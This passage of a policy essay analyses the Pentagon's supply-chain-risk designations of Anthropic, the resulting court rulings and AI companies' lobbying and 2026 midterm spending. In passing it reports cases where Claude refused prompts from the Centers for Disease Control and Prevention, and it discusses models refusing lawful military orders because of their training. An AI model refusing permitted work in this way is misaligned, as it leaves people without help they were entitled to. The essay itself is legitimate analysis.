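The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the full § 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

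The whole justification in the California record was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei. He described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable Claude during a military operation. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

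According to the extracts OpenAI published, its contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract barred the models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required a human in control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the contract held the Pentagon to existing rules, even if the government later relaxed them.

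OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and provided its models through the cloud. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. A developer that runs the filters may be better able to stop a particular use than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to a supplier having technical control than to one openly claiming a say over lawful uses.

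### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had treated Anthropic unlawfully.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that criticism. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memo, which linked the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that the real cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, and noted that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred that accepting the terms would not have prevented the government's actions. That inference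 is strong but not conclusive, because the refusal itself could have caused distrust that would have remained even if Anthropic had later accepted the terms.

She also held that Anthropic, as an American company, had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the designation took effect, since nothing made the matter urgent. A hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to disable Claude on military systems. The government stopped disputing that point during the case, and its lawyers instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

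Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open dispute over contract terms. Congress also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to its committees why they would not work, but he sent them identical letters with no such discussion.

Lin struck down the designation and Hegseth's wider ban. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed the argument well enough.

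### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Hickey's (2026) *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* explains that challenges under § 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered Anthropic's case, No. 26-1049. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

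On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, whereas § 3252 refers to an "adversary". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the majority concluded that the supplier need not have hostile intent; it was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military could do with it.

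By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model, its ability to supply updates, and past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. The California record includes one such case, in which the public version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

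| Issue | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct that counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also ordinary training and use restrictions that could limit military use |
| Reason for the designation | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
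| Lack of advance notice | A violation of due process | A harmless error |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains much of the split between the two courts, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that he had a different motive for each.

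The majority's reasoning also applies to every other AI developer, since they all train their models and none can fully predict them. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's models are black boxes too, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other.

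The remaining issue is trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". An army can reasonably prefer a supplier that has not announced limits. That is a reason to buy from someone else, but showing that the company is a security risk takes a further argument.

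### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

The Act's wording gives her conclusion some support. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only similar things. On that reading, "any person" extends the law to a disloyal American employee or a domestic hacker, but a disagreement over contract terms still isn't manipulation. The majority can answer that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than it had used in § 3252, presumably for a reason.

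On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is difficult to accept because, as the National Law Review notes, the ruling could turn a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one that officials can use against domestic companies whose terms get in their way.

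On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive. Three cases are too few to support a firm forecast, but they show that the full court does not always defer to the president.

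The § 4713 designation remains in force, but it is much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. Once a Pentagon official applies the order to a contract, the contractor may not use Claude for that work but, according to Mondaq's analysis, may generally keep using it in unrelated business.

### Should a supplier be able to limit an army?

Hegseth and Trump hold power through an election, and Congress can question them, cut their budgets or remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier's policy stops a commander from doing something Congress has allowed, the supplier has in effect added a law of its own. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, puts this argument at the centre of the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The think tank argues that officials accountable to the public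 must decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

The argument is stronger for AI models because a model, unlike a tank, might refuse an order as a result of training that the buyer can't inspect. Tests before delivery will catch many problems but cannot cover every situation in a war. And if each supplier set its own limits, an operation using five companies' products would have to satisfy five policies.

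These are good reasons for the Pentagon to insist on its terms and go elsewhere if it doesn't get them. They are weaker reasons for punishing a supplier that offers to leave. The government answers that ending its own contracts would not be enough, because Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside another contractor's product. That is a real problem, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already have ways to deal with subcontractors.

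The case for Anthropic starts with a company's freedom to decline a sale. A company that may refuse to make a weapon can surely sell software for some military purposes and not others, as long as the buyer knows the terms in advance. Anthropic also has a point about gaps in the law. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never passed it. An AI system could quickly assemble millions of these records into profiles, which would take a person years, so a standard of "lawful" use probably permits more than legislators had in mind.

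But one supplier's refusal did little to stop the Pentagon, which could turn to OpenAI and xAI. Its main effect came through publicity, as the dispute led people to ask what OpenAI had agreed to, and OpenAI then strengthened its terms on surveillance. Anthropic's free-speech claim therefore matters more than its right to withhold Claude, because a government that can punish suppliers for explaining why they refused can prevent such public argument.

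Admiring Anthropic's refusal raises the question of whether Musk had the same right when he refused Ukraine coverage near Crimea. The cases differ in ways that don't depend on whose politics one prefers. Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon signed up, applied them to whole categories of use, and offered to help the Pentagon leave. Musk gave his answer during an attack, when the Ukrainians had no time to find an alternative. A right to refuse is much easier to defend if the supplier must use it early and by a general rule.

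### Leaving the limits to Congress

A third view is that Congress, rather than Hegseth or Amodei, should set the rules for military AI. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, is among those who hold it. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration, and legislators would have to vote on it in public. The government argued that elected officials should settle these questions, but that argument gives Congress a better claim than a single cabinet member who wants unrestricted discretion.

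Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is a department directive that the secretary can rewrite. Congress could put a version of it into law and say which kinds of bulk data analysis need a warrant.

One objection is that Congress is slow, and someone has to decide in the meantime what the contracts allow. Another is that Congress may not enforce the limits it sets. In this dispute, § 3252 already required the secretary to explain why milder measures would not work. When his letters left out the explanation, the committees apparently did not ask for it, and the company had to sue to enforce a safeguard that Congress had written for itself. New limits on surveillance would be even harder to enforce, because most of the relevant uses would be secret and the people under surveillance would not know they had grounds to sue.

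Congress might also choose looser limits than Anthropic's. Anyone who takes this third view has to accept that result, although a company would still be free to turn down the work.

### Who had power over whom

The government was able to impose serious costs on Anthropic within days. Agencies blocked Claude over a weekend, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

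The company nevertheless listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The threat may still have been serious, because Lin's injunction had blocked the widest measures since March. Without it, every company that sold to the military would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

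The government's own need for Anthropic's models also held it back. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Yet on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that it barred weapons development and battlefield management, restrictions that go beyond the two prohibitions Lin found the company still defending in February.

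In republican theory, domination is the power to interfere with others at will, and Anthropic had little such power over the Pentagon. Its prohibitions were fixed and known, it could not enforce them remotely, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The most worrying detail is Michael's claim that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call the company during an operation to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have increased the company's power, because officers who had to ask for an exception in the middle of a battle would depend on the company more than if they knew it would always refuse.

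The Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before he announced it, but the Pentagon gave the company no formal notice of the case against it and no chance to respond. The Pentagon also went beyond what any statute allowed until a judge stopped it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves much of that power in place, since officials may now designate a supplier that intends no harm, and a court may treat their failure to give notice as harmless. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, which gives contractors a reason to keep quiet about their own concerns. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

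The Americans whose data the Pentagon might analyse had less power than either side. They had no part in the negotiations, and they can't see how the military uses any model on classified systems. The surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract is meant to protect them, but only OpenAI and the Pentagon are parties to the contract.

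## How companies shape regulation and elections

Limits on military surveillance in the United States that don't depend on one company's contract have to come from Congress. AI companies, their executives and their investors try to influence Congress and the states by lobbying, giving technical advice, hiring former officials and, in 2026, helping to fund groups that spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful, because legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. But it is hard to tell when that influence has made a rule worse for everybody else.

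### What counts as regulatory capture

The modern argument starts with "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He treated regulation as something industries want and politicians supply. A government can give an industry money, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few firms share the benefits, so each has good reason to organise and pay for a campaign, while the costs are spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to follow the issue. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

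Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in the article that made the idea famous. He did claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disputes on ProMarket. Sunstein argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter. If he is right, a company can gain a lot by influencing those beliefs.

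*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) sets a stricter test for capture, because people often allege it without showing what caused a policy. Under its definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, capture occurs when an industry intentionally and repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A meeting between a minister and a lobbyist doesn't prove this, and neither does a rule that companies like, since the public may benefit from it too.

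The test depends on knowing what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests on ProMarket starting with what Congress wrote into law and asking how far special interests have pulled policy away from it. He treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. This approach works well for a drug regulator with a clear statute but badly for AI in the United States, where Congress has not passed a general AI law and companies may be trying to keep it from ever passing a strict one. Comparing early and late drafts of a bill can help, but the first draft does not necessarily serve the public best.

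### Why governments may defer without being asked

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses, unlike the industries Stigler described, often don't have to ask for what they want. In a market economy, companies decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to hire. Voters blame the government if those decisions leave them without work, but the government can't order companies to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Officials therefore consider what companies will tolerate even before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business".

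This is a form of structural power. It falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition because the industry has done nothing to cause the result, even if the public ends up with the same weak rule that lobbying would have produced.

Lindblom's critics, notably David Vogel, pointed out that American business lost many fights over environmental and consumer protection in the decade before the book appeared. The privileged position must therefore vary with whether a company can credibly go elsewhere and how much people want what it offers. A town that doesn't want an investment has little reason to defer to the investor. Lindblom also thought that business shaped voters' own wishes, so that they rarely challenged it on fundamental matters. Data centres are a difficult case for that part of his theory. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports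 that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### What experts saw in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

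| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying its computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and sharing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
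| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none at all, while only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. This differs from Stigler's theory, in which established firms want regulation because it keeps other firms out.

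The counts show which channels the experts thought important, but not how much each one changed policy. They also cover a period before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Experts singled out donations in only four interviews, but donations became far more important within two years. One expert thought AI companies had no reason to seek protection from competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful, but that reasoning is now out of date.

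### Lobbying, advice, jobs and warnings

Companies may tell officials something different from what they tell the public. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023, shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had travelled the world calling for AI regulation. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, though it gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and some legislators had their own doubts about the high-risk label. Wei and colleagues found that companies commonly support regulation much less in private than in public.

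Technical advice can influence a law before anyone drafts it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that legislators who know they understand little turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Experts told Wei and colleagues that such policies were setting the agenda for regulation. California later required large developers to publish similar documents, and Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill that it already did so. Legislators had a model that companies had already tried, but their starting point was what those companies had found tolerable.

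A company can also hire people who know how governments work. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models in November 2023. The final Act kept the rules but made them lighter for many open-source models. O's contacts probably helped Mistral get officials to listen, although the French government had its own reasons to protect a promising national company. In Washington, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

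Companies also warn that regulation will drive investment away. In August 2024, when California was considering an AI safety bill, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that it could slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Such warnings state openly the pressure that Lindblom described as silent, which at least lets opponents answer them. California passed a milder safety law the following year, and OpenAI is still based in San Francisco.

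### What later research adds

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), looked for industry influence in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases that fitted them. The most common patterns were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of existing law.

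These cases show that the tactics are widespread, but many would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A chief executive who complains about red tape, for example, has tried to influence policy but may not have succeeded. Journalists are also more likely to report contentious behaviour than routine, helpful technical briefings, so the articles can't show how much of the industry's contact with governments is harmful.

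In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They were testing the theory that companies win by giving regulators more technical material than anyone else can match, which is known as information capture. They extracted the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length.

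The evidence gave the theory little support. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, even though the industry calls for policy based on evidence.

But businesses may be dividing the work between companies and the trade associations that usually represent them. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only a small number of citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further study.

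Influence is also easiest to see in public comments, so a company that can meet officials privately has less need to file them. Even when an agency cites a comment, the comment may have had little effect on the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule from a lawsuit.

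### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 changed under pressure from AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing a provision that would have let the state act before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his own company, xAI.

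California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lindblom would have expected a governor to consider that number without being lobbied. But Newsom had also heard from companies, investors and members of Congress who opposed the bill, so nobody can tell how much he deferred to the industry unprompted and how much the bill's opponents persuaded him.

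Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law relies mainly on disclosure and leaves out the duty to hire outside auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

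New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which state assemblyman Alex Bores helped write. The industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded the sponsors to replace much of the text with wording close to that of SB 53. The maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result when Hochul signed the bill in December, and the legislature adopted her changes in 2026.

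OpenAI and Anthropic continued to back state bills in 2026, but not always the same ones. *WIRED* reported in April that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. Under the bill, a developer that published safety reports would generally not be liable for a catastrophe unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

Over two years, companies became more supportive as the requirements became lighter. New York comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry campaigned against a bill that legislators had already passed, and Governor Hochul then weakened it. But Hochul could argue that matching laws in two large states would be easier to enforce than different ones. And because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, California's choice in 2025 was arguably between a modest law and no law.

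### Replacing state laws with a federal one

A company that dislikes the laws of several states can ask Congress to override them, which lawyers call federal pre-emption. OpenAI asked the White House for this in March 2025. It argued that differing state rules would burden American developers while Chinese competitors caught up, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a strong model at low cost. Wei and colleagues had already heard of companies using the "AI arms race" with China as an argument against regulation.

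In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. The White House also pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia later won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against money from AI companies.

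A single national standard has advantages, because developers sell the same model in every state and a small company will find it harder than Google to follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress has to write that standard first. The 2025 House clause would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a comparable federal law, leaving companies with fewer obligations than either level of government might have chosen. *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), an essay in Social Europe, argues more generally that large technology companies and populist politicians both see regulators and courts as obstacles, for different reasons. The pressure on Fiefia fits that account, although there is no public evidence that a company asked for it.

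### Sincere support and rules that burden rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Stigler's theory makes the suspicion reasonable. The economist Sam Peltzman gives examples from other industries, such as the expensive tests that new drugs must pass and the costly rules that American banks have had to follow since 2010. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises his argument that such rules may protect the public and still favour large firms, which can spread the cost more easily.

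The evidence that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors is fairly weak. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts start-ups. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when training a leading model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of government regulation, says that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers against competitors.

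A company can also gain, less obviously, by asking for a law that requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such a law because it costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. This describes Anthropic's position on SB 53 quite well. The endorsement could still be sincere, since a company that believes in its precautions would also want its rivals to adopt them, but it committed Anthropic to little that it wasn't already doing.

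Outsiders can't observe motives, so it is better to compare how companies act when supporting regulation would hurt their business. Support is more convincing if a company backs rules that would burden it more than its rivals, lets somebody else enforce them, and takes the same position in private. Anthropic's record is mixed. It asked California not to enforce rules until harm had occurred, but it also gave money to a group that campaigns for stricter rules than the industry generally wants. Its 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause development is consistent both with wanting a law that would bind everyone and with just wanting to keep up with competitors.

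OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its president, Greg Brockman, acted separately. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, while Brockman was a leading donor to the political group that tried to defeat Bores, who helped write the act. The Illinois bill would have protected OpenAI from lawsuits in exchange for reports that it already had reason to publish. Whether or not OpenAI is sincere, a legislator can judge that exchange by asking who would pay for the damage from a catastrophe if the developer did not.

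### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and favors light regulation with one set of national rules. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, as opposing a freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, the two sides shouldn't be called simply pro- and anti-regulation, because both accept some rules and agree on protecting children online.

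Some news reports describe Public First as funded by Anthropic and others as funded by its founders, and both descriptions are partly right. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, a nonprofit, starting with $20 million in February, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The gift can still increase campaign spending, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so voters can't tell who paid for most of what Public First spent.

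The table combines figures from a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit with the donors that Stan and Sledge name.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei, and Anthropic through the nonprofit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

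Leading the Future supported Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, who was in one of the two uncalled races. She has since lost to the Democrat Scott Colom, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. Bloomberg didn't name the other race, so Leading the Future's final total is either 41 or 42.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

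Leading the Future won about 85 per cent of its races and Public First about 59 per cent, but the first group mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 97 per cent chance each, and that the other eight had a 30 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show what to expect if the group's money had no effect at all:

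40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2 wins

The actual total was 41. A group that spends only in close races will win fewer of them, even if it changes several results.

Sledge analysed federal records and found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and Stan puts the final figure at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. The super PAC had spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

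In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and estimated that its average persuasive effect on voters in American general elections was about zero. Contact was more persuasive in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party.

Voters may also not know what a campaign is about. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober in a Texas primary. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination, but the people who voted for him can hardly be said to have approved a policy on AI. Disclosure is also incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a campaign-finance watchdog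 alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Bores, Musk and the Democratic wave

The two networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation, even though the side that spent less appears to have won. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios reported that Nathan Calvin, of the AI advocacy group Encode, took the fact that Leading the Future did not celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused the result. But Calvin is on the other side of the argument, and a group that had helped to defeat a popular cause might also prefer to keep quiet.

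According to Bloomberg, Musk spent over $445 million on the election, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Musk was backing a party across the board, so his spending is better evidence of what a very rich man can do in an election than of the AI industry's influence on regulation.

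Leading the Future also lost the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, though Bloomberg reported $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

It is unclear whether AI money now harms the candidates who receive it. Some evidence suggests that it does. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with shaping several important races. In an exit poll cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. But Republicans lost in many places that year, with an unpopular war in Iran and high living costs against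 them, and Graham might have lost by more without the money. The defeats in Texas and South Carolina show that money could not overcome a strong national swing, but they do not show that it had no effect.

### Whether the threat works better than the spending

Leading the Future may not need to win many elections if it can frighten legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says it wanted to "intimidate" them into staying away from AI safety. It follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more efforts on the scale of the one against Bores, but members of Congress considering sponsoring a bill can't know whether it would target them.

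The claim that pro-AI election spending deters legislators from regulating AI is hard to test because legislators leave no record of the bills they decide not to write. The visible evidence from November is mostly against it. Wiener won a House seat with help from Public First, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had made Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat in Ohio. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

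But these people all chose to speak out, and anyone who was deterred would have stayed silent. A better test would be to compare the number of AI bills legislators sponsor in 2027 with the number they sponsored before the Bores campaign, and check whether members in vulnerable seats hold back more than the rest. The results would still be hard to interpret, because Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter rules, now promises to oppose candidates the industry supports.

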